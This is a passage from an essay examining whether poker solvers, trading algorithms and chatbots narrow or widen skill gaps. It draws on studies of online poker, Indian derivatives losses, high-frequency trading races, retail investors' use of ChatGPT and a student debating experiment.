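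Individual players' experiences are also a poor guide. *Poker as a Domain of Expertise* (Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation of 900 equally skilled players, each with an average win rate of 3 big blinds per 100 hands and a big blind of one euro. After 200,000 hands, the luckiest was more than €15,000 ahead and the unluckiest had lost about €5,000. A professional whose income halves after solvers arrive may therefore just have been unlucky.

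Even a reliable measurement of falling win rates among professionals would not by itself show that the skill gap had narrowed. Suppose three professionals play three weaker players, each of whom loses 20 bb/100 to them, so the professionals win 20 each. If the weaker players study with a solver and halve their losses, the professionals win 10 each. If instead nobody improves but a fourth professional replaces one of the weaker players, the two remaining weaker players still lose 20 each and the four professionals again win 10 each, although the skill gap has not changed.

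### How closely people follow the solver

The limited evidence suggests that poker players have learned the general direction of solver strategy but not its exact frequencies. If solvers had made everyone play alike, players' decisions should be closer to the solver's.

Experience was already bringing players closer to equilibrium before solvers became common. In *Blind Stealing* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2013), experienced online players and novices played a simplified form of hold'em, and the experienced players started closer to the equilibrium strategy. In both groups, however, play varied too much between individuals to fit equilibrium.

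*Human Behavior vs Game Theory Optimal*, a student thesis (Hirose, 2025), compared a solver's advice with the play in more than 8,000 online hands that Hirose had played and recorded. Players bet more often than the solver recommended, but they bet more often in the situations where the solver also did. One person's games can't represent online poker as a whole, and the thesis doesn't show which players had studied with solvers.

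*The Greed Tax*, by the poker coach freenachos, examined last-round bets by much stronger players, GGPoker regulars who had each played at least 100,000 hands at high stakes. When they bet 80% to 100% of the pot, they held three of a kind or better 8.7 percentage points more often than the solver would have. They also folded more often than the solver against bets of every size. freenachos sells training to fix such errors, so independent figures would be useful.

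Some of these apparent errors may be good play. In the example with a bet of 100, a caller who knows that fewer than one bet in three is a bluff should always fold. If high-stakes regulars rarely bluff with large bets, folding more often against those bets is correct. This reasoning doesn't apply to small bets, which these players made with weak hands too often.

Equilibrium strategies are difficult to follow partly because they require people to choose at random, which people do badly. The coach mentions a survey in which about 200,000 viewers of the YouTube channel Veritasium picked a number from 1 to 100, and their choices clustered on numbers such as 37 and 73. A player who remembers that the solver bluffs with half of its weak hands still has to choose which half without falling into a pattern.

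### Who studies

Professionals say they study with solvers. Noam Brown, one of the creators of Pluribus, said in a 2023 interview that professionals "all use bots as training tools", as quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Liv Boeree, a former professional, told Scientific American that anyone who tried to play for high stakes without a solver would "get eaten alive". She said some players rejected solvers and were mostly left behind.

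These statements come from insiders and describe the highest level of play. There seems to be no good survey of how many recreational players study with solvers, or how well. Still, someone who plays a few evenings a month has little reason to spend hours with a solver, and on Lichess, too, stronger players were more willing to study their losses.

If professionals do most of the studying, solvers probably narrowed the skill gap among the professionals who used them and widened it between those players and everyone else. This would fit Boeree's account. It could also explain why professionals feel that the game has become harder, since the opponents they meet most often are other professionals, who have improved. But this is a guess, and testing it would require records that link individual players' results to their study.

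### What the house takes

The figures from Potter van Loon and colleagues allow an estimate of whether the best players of 2009–2010 still made a profit after the fee. Players' winnings add up to zero before the fee, so dividing the average account's net loss by the average number of hands gives the fee per 100 hands. The table subtracts that fee from the later winnings of players who ranked in the best and worst tenths in the first six months. All figures are in bb/100.

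| Big blind | Average fee | Best tenth before fee | Best tenth after fee | Worst tenth after fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 9.4 | +6.8 | −2.6 | −10.7 |
| $2 | 5.1 | +3.8 | −1.3 | −10.3 |
| $10 | 1.8 | +5.8 | +4.0 | −3.7 |

On this estimate, the formerly best players still made money after fees only at the highest stakes. Their true results were probably better, because the best players tend to play fewer hands to the end and so pay less than the average fee, and because sites return part of the fee to regular customers. Even so, the estimate shows that their margins were small, and at the lowest stakes their skill advantage was worth less than the fee.

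Paterson and Sanders report that in early 2023 their program, Patrick, used exploitative play over 64,267 hands at a real-money site with a big blind of two cents. It won 13.8 bb/100 before the fee, paid 10.8 to the site and kept 3.0, or about $39 for eight weeks of play.

The developers put the margin of error at about 2 bb/100, which looks too small. Given the typical variation in results that Palomäki and colleagues describe, chance alone would produce an error of about 3 bb/100 in a sample of this size, and errors twice as large would not be unusual. Patrick clearly beat its opponents before the fee but may have made no real profit after it.

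Patrick's opponents lost 13.0 bb/100 on average. If they paid about the same fee as Patrick, more than four-fifths of their loss went to the site. A beginner at these stakes who used a solver to become exactly as good as the other players would then still lose about 10.8 bb/100.

### When losing players leave

In the second half of the 2009–2010 data, nine of the ten groups of regulars at the lowest stakes won money before the fee. Their winnings must have come from people outside those groups, who had played fewer than 1,000 hands in the first half or had only just joined. The busiest 1% of accounts played 58.5% of all hands, so a small number of regulars split the money lost by a very large number of occasional players.

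Losing players might then leave faster as regulars improve, costing both the professionals and the site money. The old data support this only partly. Accounts with worse results did play fewer hands. Potter van Loon and colleagues suggest that losses may have used up some people's budgets, or that players with more practice simply played better. But among people who played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, 59% of the worst tenth played again in the next six months, compared with 57% of the best tenth. Some of the winners who didn't return had presumably moved up to stakes that the data didn't cover.

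It is also unclear whether solvers have driven people away. Boeree said that poker had boomed since the pandemic, with record numbers entering the World Series of Poker. But these are live tournaments, and the amateurs who enter them for the experience may not be the people who used to lose money regularly online.

### Bots and live help

A bot is a program that plays by itself on an account that appears to belong to a person. Bots were winning money well before commercial solvers became common. *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling* (2012), a press report reproduced by Stop Predatory Gambling, describes bots good enough to win tens of thousands of dollars. PokerStars closed the bot accounts it identified and confiscated their winnings. Potter van Loon and colleagues counted every account as a player, so some of their successful "players" may have been bots.

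The best-documented large operation began with students in Siberia. *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker*, a Bloomberg Businessweek feature (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024), describes how the group, known as Bot Farm Corporation, developed software that outplayed people and made large profits. According to Longreads' extract from the feature (2024), before they had software, the Omsk students borrowed money from their parents and paid for friends to play in return for a share of the profits. They practiced with dried pasta as chips, and a university lecturer taught them probability theory off the books.

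These people were already skilled, and the software let them earn money from their skill at many more tables than they could have played themselves. The help desk program passed on experts' habits to novices, but in poker the novices were the opponents, and they lost money to the software.

Chellel, quoted in Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker*, argues that the game's whole economy depends on players who lose. Without their money, professionals would make no profit and sites would collect no fees. A bot that replaces a professional may make no difference to an occasional player, who would have lost to either. But if bots fill more seats, each occasional player faces more strong opponents, loses faster and has more reason to quit.

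Live help affects the gap differently from study because someone who studies has to remember what the solver did in thousands of situations, while someone with live help only has to follow instructions. In the example, a weak player who always calls loses 400 to an observant professional over four hands. With live advice to call half the time, the same player loses only 300, without having learned anything. Of all the uses of a solver, this one probably helps the weakest players most.

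Poker sites don't allow players to use solvers while playing. *Poker Tools* (Ramiro, 2026) compares what PokerStars, partypoker and GGPoker permit and ban during play. If sites allowed everyone to use the same live advice, somebody would still win each hand, unlike in correspondence chess, where equally assisted players nearly always draw. But over thousands of hands the cards would even out, and every player would on average lose the site's fee, as in the staked chess game where both players use an engine.

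Secret solver use takes money from honest players, as secret engine use does in chess, but luck makes it harder to notice in poker. An opponent who calls at the right moment may be cheating, skilled or lucky, and one evening of play isn't enough to tell which.

Cheaper programs will probably make both problems worse. *PokerSkill* (2026) describes a language model that follows written poker rules, without poker training or a solver. Its results against a strong program were within the margin of error of those of much more expensive systems. Margins of error can be wide in poker, so this doesn't prove that it plays equally well. Murgoci and colleagues also cite work in which language models struggled to match specialized programs, especially against equilibrium play. But a weaker bot can still profit at low stakes if it beats occasional players by more than the fee.

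## Algorithmic trading

Unlike poker sites, stock exchanges allow programs that act by themselves. In algorithmic trading, a program decides when to send an order, at what price or for what quantity. Many of these programs follow fixed rules and do not learn, so they may not all count as AI. But they make a great deal of money in markets where millions of people also trade, and India's market regulator has published detailed figures on who wins and who loses.

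### When trading is zero-sum

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as an index of share prices. In a futures contract, one trader agrees to buy the index from another at a set price on a later date. If they agree on 100 and the index is at 110 on that date, the buyer gains 10 and the seller loses 10. At 90, the result is reversed. Their gains and losses add up to zero before brokers, the exchange and the state take their fees.

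An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a set price. Suppose the buyer pays 3 for the right to buy the index at 100. If the index rises to 110, the buyer gains 7 after subtracting the price of the option, and the seller loses 7. If the index ends below 100, the buyer lets the option lapse and the seller keeps the 3. Sellers of such options tend to win small amounts often and lose a large amount occasionally.

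Shareholders can all grow richer as companies prosper, but this growth hardly matters over very short periods. A year has roughly 100,000 minutes of trading, so a share that returns 7% a year gains about 0.00007% in a typical minute. Even a cheap trade costs hundreds of times as much. Someone who buys and sells within a minute can therefore profit only at the expense of other traders.

A contract can also be zero-sum in money and still leave both sides better off. A pension fund that owns Indian shares may hedge by selling futures on the index. If share prices fall, the futures make up for part of the loss, and if prices rise, the fund loses on the futures but gains on its shares. As with insurance, the fund may lose money on the futures over the years and still value the steadier result, although anyone who saw only its derivatives account would think it traded badly.

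### Where individuals' money went

*Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) adds up the gains and losses of everyone who traded derivatives on Indian shares and share indexes. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's financial markets regulator, released the study in August. It gives amounts in crore (1 crore is 10 million).

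In the year to March 2026, individuals lost ₹72,243 crore (around $8 billion) before transaction costs. Proprietary firms, which trade with their own money, made ₹44,483 crore, and foreign investors made ₹13,896 crore. Companies, mutual funds and other domestic institutions shared the remaining ₹13,900 crore or so. Gains and losses match almost exactly because the market is zero-sum.

About 8.8 million individuals traded that year. According to records from 15 large brokers, which cover about 90% of them, 82.1% lost money before costs and 87.7% after costs. Costs turned gains into losses for about 440,000 people.

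Transaction costs made up about ₹24,900 crore, or 27%, of the ₹91,685 crore that these individuals lost. Brokers' fees were the largest of these costs, followed by a tax on trades. Most of what individuals lost therefore went to other traders. At the smallest online poker stakes, by contrast, the site may take more than four-fifths of what typical players lose.

If individuals had traded just as much but as well as the institutions, breaking even before costs, their average loss would have been about ₹32,000 instead of ₹117,000. These are large sums for many of the traders. Among those whose income SEBI knew, 73% declared less than ₹500,000 a year, and this group lost about ₹103,000 on average.

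### What comes with the algorithm

Traders that Patankar and Rath classify as algorithmic made 99% of the profits of proprietary firms and foreign investors over the two years to March 2026. A trader counts as algorithmic if a program placed even one of their orders during the year, so the figure would include all the profits of a firm whose staff made nearly all its money by hand. Outlook Business presented the figure as a sign of sophisticated traders' technological advantage, but the classification is too broad to support that conclusion.

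The table gives gross results for the two years, in ₹ crore.

| Group | Placed at least one algorithmic order | Placed none |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary firms | +89,452 | +985 |
| Foreign investors | +44,689 | +291 |
| Companies and trusts | +10,825 | +3,417 |
| Mutual funds | +8,208 | 0 |
| Partnerships | +7,260 | +429 |
| Banks, insurers and similar institutions | +364 | −38 |
| Individuals | −51,728 | −118,396 |

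Individuals lost money whether or not their orders were labeled as placed by a program, and almost every kind of institution made money either way. Trader type therefore predicted gains and losses better than program use did.

Firms with the label made much more on average than firms without it. In the second year, 323 of the 693 proprietary firms had the label. If the numbers were similar in the first year, the average firm with the label made about a hundred times as much as the average firm without it. But firms that trade by program also tend to have more capital, faster connections and more specialists. A firm with a hundred times the capital would earn far more even if its program made no better decisions than a person. Patankar and Rath say that their analysis is descriptive and doesn't establish causes. To isolate the effect of the program, researchers would need to compare similar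 firms with and without one, or the same firm before and after it adopted one.

Professionals may also have won because they sold the options that most individual traders were buying. According to Outlook Business's report on SEBI's findings, nearly 97% of individual traders mainly bought options and only about 2% mainly sold them. Sellers were the only group with a positive median return on their capital. Selling options doesn't require an algorithm, but it does require enough capital to survive an occasional large loss. The median can also make selling look more profitable than it is. Someone who earns 3 in nine months out of ten and loses 40 in the tenth has a median monthly result of +3 but a total of −13.

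Foreign investors' derivatives profits may also have offset losses on shares, which the study doesn't count. These investors accounted for only about 7% of turnover but held a quarter to a third of the contracts outstanding at the end of each day, which suggests that many were hedging. In the first three months of 2026, for example, India's main share index fell by about 15%, and a fund that had sold futures would have gained on them while its shares lost value.

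The label is least informative for individuals. About 15% of them had it in the second year, but this group includes people who may never have used a program of their own and whose brokers automatically closed their positions near the end of the trading day. The labeled individuals accounted for about 30% of individuals' total losses, roughly twice their share of the traders. Automatic closing mostly affects people who trade within the day, and they may lose more for other reasons. These figures therefore don't show whether people who ran their own programs did better or worse than the rest.

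### Profits and volume

Patankar and Rath also ranked proprietary firms by turnover. In the year to March 2026, the top ten made ₹33,124 crore, about three-quarters of the whole group's profit. More than 300 other proprietary firms also had algorithms, so having one was not enough to reach the top ten.

The same ten firms did about 85% of the group's options trading, which produced nearly all of its profit. They therefore earned only about half as much per rupee traded as the smaller firms. Their advantage seems to have been volume rather than better individual trades. This fits market making, in which a firm offers to buy and sell throughout the day and earns a small margin on each trade. A program suits this work because it can update thousands of prices at once, but a firm also needs enough capital to trade at those prices.

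Even the 20 individuals who traded most lost a combined ₹77 crore before costs. Apart from people with tiny accounts, the share of individuals who lost money rose steadily with turnover in options over the two years, from about 86% of those who traded between ₹10,000 and ₹100,000 to about 95% of those who traded more than ₹10 crore.

The heaviest traders can be more likely to lose money even if they are no worse at trading. Suppose a trader loses 2 per trade on average, but the result of a single trade typically varies by 20 in either direction. After four trades, the expected loss of 8 is small compared with the effect of luck, and the trader has about a 42% chance of being ahead. After 400 trades, the expected loss is 800 and the chance of being ahead is about 2%. A program that placed more orders for this trader would make a loss more likely, unless it also improved the average trade.

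Experience didn't help much either. In the year to March 2026, 87.8% of new traders lost money, as did 87.7% of those who had traded in an earlier year. Outlook Business reports that around 90% of people who kept trading after two straight years of losses lost money again. Patankar and Rath cite similar evidence from Brazil, where Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti found that 97% of those who day-traded index futures for more than 300 days lost money. Unlike a customer's payroll problem, a market changes when people learn to predict it, so what a trader has learned may soon be useless.

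### The race for stale prices

In share trading, the best-measured advantage of programs is speed. An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell each share at stated prices. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at 99.99 and sell it at 100.01, hoping to earn the difference, called the spread. If the price of index futures in Chicago then jumps and the share is now worth 100.10, anyone can buy it for 100.01 until the market maker updates the offer.

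The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, and rival firms send messages to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the firm whose message arrives first wins. When a rival wins, traders say it has picked off a stale price. All the firms in the race have the same information, because they can all see the price in Chicago.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argued that exchanges create these opportunities by processing orders one at a time in continuous time. They found that the prices of closely related assets, which normally move together, stop doing so completely over thousandths of a second. They estimated that one such opportunity, trading between futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares and a fund that tracks the index, was worth about $75 million a year. Competition had raised the speed a firm needed to profit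 from these opportunities but had not made them smaller or rarer.

A small example shows why firms keep paying for speed even when the total profit doesn't grow. Suppose trading on stale prices yields 60 a year in total, and two equally fast firms win 30 each. One firm can buy a faster connection for 20, win every race and keep 40. The other firm then earns nothing, so it buys the connection too. The firms are equally fast again and win 30 each, but each keeps only 10 after paying for the connection. Neither gains by giving up the connection alone, because the slower firm would win nothing.

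Fast trading connections are expensive. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a private cable built in 2010 for $300 million, about what the S&P 500 trade is worth over four years. Firms have since added microwave links and rented space beside or on top of exchange buildings.

### How much the winners take

Ordinary market data contain only the orders that succeeded, so researchers could not tell from them when traders had raced each other. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, solved this problem with records of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts, which Britain's financial regulator had used its legal powers to obtain. The records cover 350 large and medium-sized companies over 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015, and contain about 2.2 billion messages.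 The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed.

The average stock among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, about one a minute. These races made up about 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner would have lost money if the trade were valued one second later.

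Six firms won 82% of the races and made 87% of the losing attempts, so they were mostly racing each other. Other traders supplied 58% of the offers that racers picked off but took only about 20% of those offers themselves, so on balance money moved from them to the fastest few firms.

The fastest firms differ in speed by only a few microseconds, a gap that would hardly matter in other settings, such as a help desk. In about 4% of races, the exchange even processed the winner's message first although it had arrived slightly later. But the winner of each race takes the whole prize, so this small gap decides who wins it.

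Aquilina and colleagues estimated that race profits came to about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. Under other reasonable assumptions, their global estimate ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They extrapolated the global figure from nine weeks of data on one exchange, and race speeds have changed since 2015, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact amount. The estimate excludes futures, currencies and bonds, where firms run similar races.

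### Cheaper trading for everyone else

Defenders of fast trading reply that it makes markets more efficient and more liquid, as Romero notes. In a liquid market, people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. When programs compete to offer the best price, spreads narrow and trading costs fall for everyone. A family that buys shares for retirement isn't competing with the market maker, but it pays less to trade, a benefit left out if we count only winners and losers.

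Aquilina and colleagues accept much of this, writing that the move from human trading floors to electronic markets has clearly reduced the cost of trading overall. However, most of the decline seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. That suggests the savings came from automation in general rather than from the latest increases in speed.

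Races make trading more expensive. A market maker who expects rivals to pick off some of its stale offers has to charge everyone a little more to cover the loss. In the London data, the average spread cost investors just over 0.03% of the value of a trade, or about £3 on £10,000. Races accounted for about 53p of that, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would cut this cost by 17%. The saving is trivial for a household but adds up for a large investment fund.

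Budish and colleagues proposed a way to keep the cheap automated trading without the races. An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as one second, and then fill them at a single price, instead of processing them continuously. In the earlier example, several firms would want to buy the share at 100.01. Since arriving first would no longer matter, they would have to outbid one another, and the price would rise towards 100.10. The market maker would then sell at close to the right price and wouldn't have to charge other customers for the risk. Firms that profit from races have a reason to oppose the change. Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators about what to do.

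Patankar and Rath say that the big proprietary firms provide most of the liquidity in India's derivatives markets and help keep spreads narrow. They didn't measure spreads, but the claim is plausible, since these firms account for about 60% of turnover. Part of what individuals lost was therefore a payment for being able to trade immediately. Someone who buys an option at 10 and sells it back a moment later at 9.80 loses 0.20 to the spread, and SEBI's figures count this as a trading loss.

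Lower trading costs may also lead people to trade more. The number of individuals trading Indian derivatives grew from about 730,000 in the year to March 2015 to 10.6 million ten years later, and Patankar and Rath list lower transaction costs and mobile apps among the reasons for the surge after 2021. People who lose money on the average trade lose less per trade when spreads narrow, but they can lose more in total if they trade more often. The family saving for retirement keeps nearly all the benefit because it trades only a few times a year.

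### Algorithms for individuals

If programs give professionals an advantage, individuals might do better with programs of their own. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), published in February 2025, set rules for this that were due to take effect that August. Brokers and companies that sell algorithms asked for more time, according to a later SEBI notice (2025). The rules applied in full only from 1 April 2026, as Priya reports in *SEBI Extends Timeline for Retail Algo Trading Framework*. The last year in Patankar and Rath's study ended the day before, so their figures can't show whether the rules changed anything, and there seem to be no published results for individuals since.

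Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported in November that the National Stock Exchange had tightened the rules on static IP access, which lets a client's program send orders from a fixed internet address. According to Akila News' *શેરબજારમાં અલ્ગો ટ્રેડિંગના નિયમો બદલાયા* (2026), a report in Gujarati, brokers may give this access only to individuals who write their own algorithms, not to those who use a vendor's ready-made ones. The restriction may protect people from programs they don't understand, but it also limits this access to people who already have a technical skill that most traders lack.

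A ready-made program could in principle substitute for an investor's discipline. An analyst quoted in Outlook Business blames repeated losses partly on people holding losing positions too long or raising their bets to win money back, and a program could follow rules against both. But it would still have to choose good trades. If it merely automated buying options that expire within hours, its users would probably lose money faster. Investors who want help choosing trades may turn to a chatbot instead.

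So far, individuals' total losses have fallen mainly because fewer people trade. In late 2024, SEBI raised the minimum size of contracts and limited the number that expire each week, and the government raised the tax on trades. In the brokers' records, the number of individual traders fell by 20% in the year to March 2026 and their total loss after costs fell by 18%, while the average loss per trader rose slightly. Patankar and Rath caution that participation had started to fall before the new rules, so the rules may not have caused all of the decline. Whatever the cause, the people who left avoided further losses, and no one has shown that an algorithm can do the same for individual traders.

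## Chatbots in the hands of investors, debaters and small firms

Few individual investors can write a trading program, but anyone can paste a company's report into ChatGPT and ask what it means. The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots help weak investors most, as the language-model assistant did with novice support agents. In a debating competition and a trial with small firms in Kenya, people who were already doing well gained most.

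### Summaries of earnings calls

Publicly traded companies usually hold an earnings call every quarter, in which managers present the latest results and answer analysts' questions. The average transcript has about 7,000 words, according to *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025). Professional investors have software to analyze these transcripts. Alex Kim, David Kim, Maximilian Muhn, Valeri Nikolaev and Eric So tested whether AI summaries would help other people understand them.

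LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes an experiment based on calls that 200 companies held between 2010 and 2022. The researchers grouped the companies into 100 pairs of similar firms and anonymized the transcripts. They asked participants a few questions to separate sophisticated investors from unsophisticated ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote two summaries of each call, one for readers with little financial knowledge and one for readers with college-level knowledge and experience of buying shares. The researchers randomly gave each participant the full transcripts, the simple summaries or the expert summaries for one pair of companies. The trial's public registration, *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions* (Muhn 2024), lists a planned sample of 1,800 people.

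Participants rated from −5 to 5 how likely each company's earnings were to fall or rise in the next year. They also divided an imaginary $1,000 between the two companies' shares and cash.

When the summary matched the reader's level, sophisticated participants' forecasts were 18% more accurate than those of similar people who read the transcripts. Unsophisticated participants' forecasts improved by 7%. The skill gap therefore widened, unless the sophisticated group's errors were already less than two-fifths as large as the other group's, which is unlikely.

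These figures are probably favorable for both groups, because they describe people who happened to receive the right version. Someone using a chatbot at home has to ask for the right level of detail, and a beginner may not know what that is.

The size of the gains also depends on how one measures accuracy. Muhn's registration converts each rating into a number from 0 (certain to fall) to 1 (certain to rise) and defines the error as the distance from the actual outcome. A rating of +3 becomes 0.8, so the error is 0.2 if earnings rise and 0.8 if they fall. This measure favors extreme ratings. If a participant correctly thinks a rise is 70% likely, the honest rating of +2 gives an average error of 0.42, while +5 gives 0.30. Some of the 18% could therefore come from summaries that made sophisticated participants more decisive rather than better informed.

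### Better forecasts and higher returns

A better forecast earns extra money only if the share price doesn't already reflect it. Suppose a share will be worth 110 if next year's earnings rise and 90 if they fall. If traders consider the two equally likely, it trades at about 100. An investor whose summary correctly puts the chance of a rise at 70% knows that the share is worth 104 and can buy it for 100, with an expected gain of 4 that comes from the seller.

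Once enough investors have read a similar summary, the share trades at 104. The forecast is as accurate as before, but investors who trade on it no longer earn anything extra and still pay transaction costs.

An investor who never read the summary also benefits from the new price. Before, they might have sold the share for 100 and given up 4, but now they get 104. Wide use of a tool can thus narrow the payoff gap between investors even if the weaker ones forecast no better than before. In chess, by contrast, a player who doesn't train isn't protected by other players' training.

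The earnings-call experiment could not capture this effect because participants invested imaginary money at historical share prices, so their choices could not move prices. Nearly all the calls also predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at a time when few investors had such summaries. MIT News quotes a TechCrunch report, apparently on the same research, that investors with GPT-4o summaries earned higher returns than those without. These returns show what an early user might have earned before trading costs, which LeCompte says the study leaves out.

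The registration does avoid one way of overstating returns, by counting short-term returns only from the market's opening on the day after the call until that day's close. The price has usually reacted to the news by the opening, so a participant could correctly judge that a call contained good news and still make nothing from buying the share.

GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage, though, because its training data included text written after these calls. Hiding the companies' names helps, but Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* that the wording of an old document can still hint at what happened later. They call this a "time-traveler's advantage". A summary that stresses the details that later proved important would look more useful in a test than it would have been at the time of the call.

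### Did ChatGPT shrink the professionals' advantage?

Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou looked for ChatGPT's effect in real trades, and Koziatek describes their results. They used ChatGPT to rate how positive 19 years of earnings calls were, then compared the ratings with the trades of retail investors, who are individuals trading their own money, and short sellers. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and most are sophisticated professionals.

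Short sellers were already trading in line with ChatGPT's ratings before it came out, presumably because they had similar software. Retail investors started to do so almost immediately after the release. When ChatGPT was out of service, the match between its ratings and retail trades almost disappeared, which is good evidence that retail investors were using it. It is less clear whether they profited, because a retail investor who buys the same share as a fund an hour later may pay a price that already includes the good news.

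Another study suggests that the professionals' advantage did shrink. Toghrul Aghbabali, Kee Chung and Sahn-Wook Huh scored how well an AI system could explain each company's financial filings to a non-expert. After ChatGPT's release, companies with high scores had less informed trading, which is trading by people who know or understand something that others don't. Trading in their shares also became cheaper. This comes from UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, an AI-written summary edited by the school's staff. The companies with high scores tended to have longer and more complex filings, so they may also have differed in other ways that affected trading after 2022.

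Li and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), who found that the spread between buying and selling prices narrowed during ChatGPT outages. Market makers widen the spread to cover losses to better-informed traders, so the narrowing suggests that ChatGPT had been helping those traders.

The two outage studies may have the same explanation. If some retail investors use ChatGPT to trade on better information, market makers face more informed customers and widen the spread for everybody. Investors who don't use ChatGPT are then worse off. But the study of company filings found that trading became cheaper after ChatGPT's release, which doesn't fit this explanation. The results may differ because that study compared longer periods. Chatbots may help some traders in the hours after news comes out, while over months prices reflect public documents better and leave less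 to exploit, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions) that used generative AI earned abnormal returns 2% to 4% a year higher than those that did not, according to *Generative AI and Asset Management*. An abnormal return is what remains after subtracting the return expected from the market and the risks the fund took. Other kinds of funds gained nothing. The paper attributes the gains to the funds' AI specialists and to ChatGPT's skill at analyzing individual companies, so the tool was more useful to those who already had expertise.

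At those rates, a $1 billion fund would make an extra $20 million to $40 million a year at other investors' expense. But the advantage may not last. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, which covers AI-driven investing since the early 2010s, found that AI hedge funds outperformed others in the early years but that their lead later shrank, even among the earliest adopters.

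### Who uses chatbots well

The earnings-call experiment gave people summaries whether or not they would have asked for them. To find out who uses chatbots by choice, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant surveyed 2,175 retail investors for *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (2024). About half came from Prolific, a survey recruitment website, and the rest were customers of the brokerage app Public.

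Of these investors, 47% had used generative AI to process financial information or make investment decisions. Among those users, 41% used it rarely and 32% at least weekly. They most often used it to interpret financial data and explain financial terms. The more than 40,000 questions that investors had typed into Public's own chatbot followed a similar pattern.

Investors with more financial education were more likely to use AI and used it for harder tasks, such as comparing companies, doing calculations and judging the tone of a document. They also gave it a wider range of material, including earnings-call transcripts. Among people who had never used AI for investing, 24% said they were unlikely to start. Blankespoor and colleagues think that some less sophisticated investors struggle to see what the tools could do for them.

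This resembles the pattern on Lichess, where stronger players were more willing to study their losses. If the survey's pattern holds among investors generally, sophisticated investors both use AI more and gain more from each use. But the survey relied on self-reports and did not measure returns, so a sophisticated investor who writes elaborate prompts may still earn no more than before. The respondents were recruited online and were probably more comfortable with technology than most investors.

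Even an investor who asks a good question has to judge the answer. To test this, Li and colleagues gave 7,114 earnings announcements from 1,000 randomly chosen companies to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Using simple prompts like those a beginner might write, they asked it to forecast earnings for the following year. They also asked it to pick the three most relevant financial measures.

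The model's forecasts were about as accurate as those of professional analysts when it chose measures similar to the ones the analysts emphasized, and worse when it did not. An expert would notice that the model had chosen an odd measure, but a beginner probably would not. The model's stated confidence was some guide to the quality of its forecasts, but it did not fall for announcements made after the model's training data ended, even though those forecasts were worse. Newer models surely forecast better, but users still have to recognize when a forecast is poor.

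The model was also better at choosing the right measures for companies that many analysts followed, whose share prices are the most likely to reflect a good forecast already. A beginner would therefore get the most reliable help with the stocks on which it is least likely to produce a profit.

Some people skip the forecasting and ask a chatbot what to buy. ThinkAdvisor reports that researchers at Rice University, Michigan State University and the University of California, Berkeley asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to manage imaginary household portfolios. The chatbots chose small numbers of companies, mostly large technology ones. One version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 investments and kept 18% to 20% of the money in the chip maker Nvidia. With 20% in a single company, a 30% fall in its share price would cost the household 6% of its portfolio.

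The chosen companies received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm, and the researchers concluded that media attention drove much of the advice. The portfolios beat the S&P 500 index, but the results were unremarkable after trading costs or compared with similar companies. The researchers deliberately asked simple questions, as an untrained person would. A professional could ask for a diversified portfolio or check the advice against other information.

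Chatbots may also change how much people invest. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, 374 people made investment decisions with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no extra source of information. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested. They found investing less difficult and were more confident in their choices. However, they could prompt the chatbot to confirm beliefs that the experimenters had planted.

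Somebody who would otherwise keep all their savings in cash would probably do well to buy a broad share fund and hold it for decades, and nobody else has to lose by it. But the same confidence could lead another person to trade single shares or options every week against professionals. This person could make better decisions and still lose more money, like the chess player who goes from one staked game a week to two.

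### A university debating competition

In a debate, one side's win is the other side's loss, and there is no market price to adjust. *When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with 142 students at two Spanish universities in March and April 2023. The students debated one-on-one about questions such as whether the state should set housing prices. Each spoke for three minutes, then had two minutes to refute the rival and conclude.

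Everyone debated the first round without AI. A randomly chosen half then received 20 minutes of ChatGPT training and could use it to prepare for the remaining debates, while the others could use only ordinary internet sources. Opponents and sides were also random. Three experienced judges, who did not know about the experiment, listened to a recording of each debate and gave each speaker up to 50 points. The speaker with the higher average score won.

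On average, students with ChatGPT scored 0.7 points higher and won 4.6 percentage points more often, but both differences could be due to chance. The effects differed between groups of students. The table gives average scores, adjusted for the first-round result and other characteristics. Because of this adjustment, scores with and without ChatGPT should be compared only within each half, not between the top and bottom halves.

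| Students | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a merit scholarship | 30.2 | 33.8 | +3.6 |
| Not on one | 30.5 | 31.0 | +0.5 |
| Top half in the first round | 30.3 | 32.0 | +1.7 |
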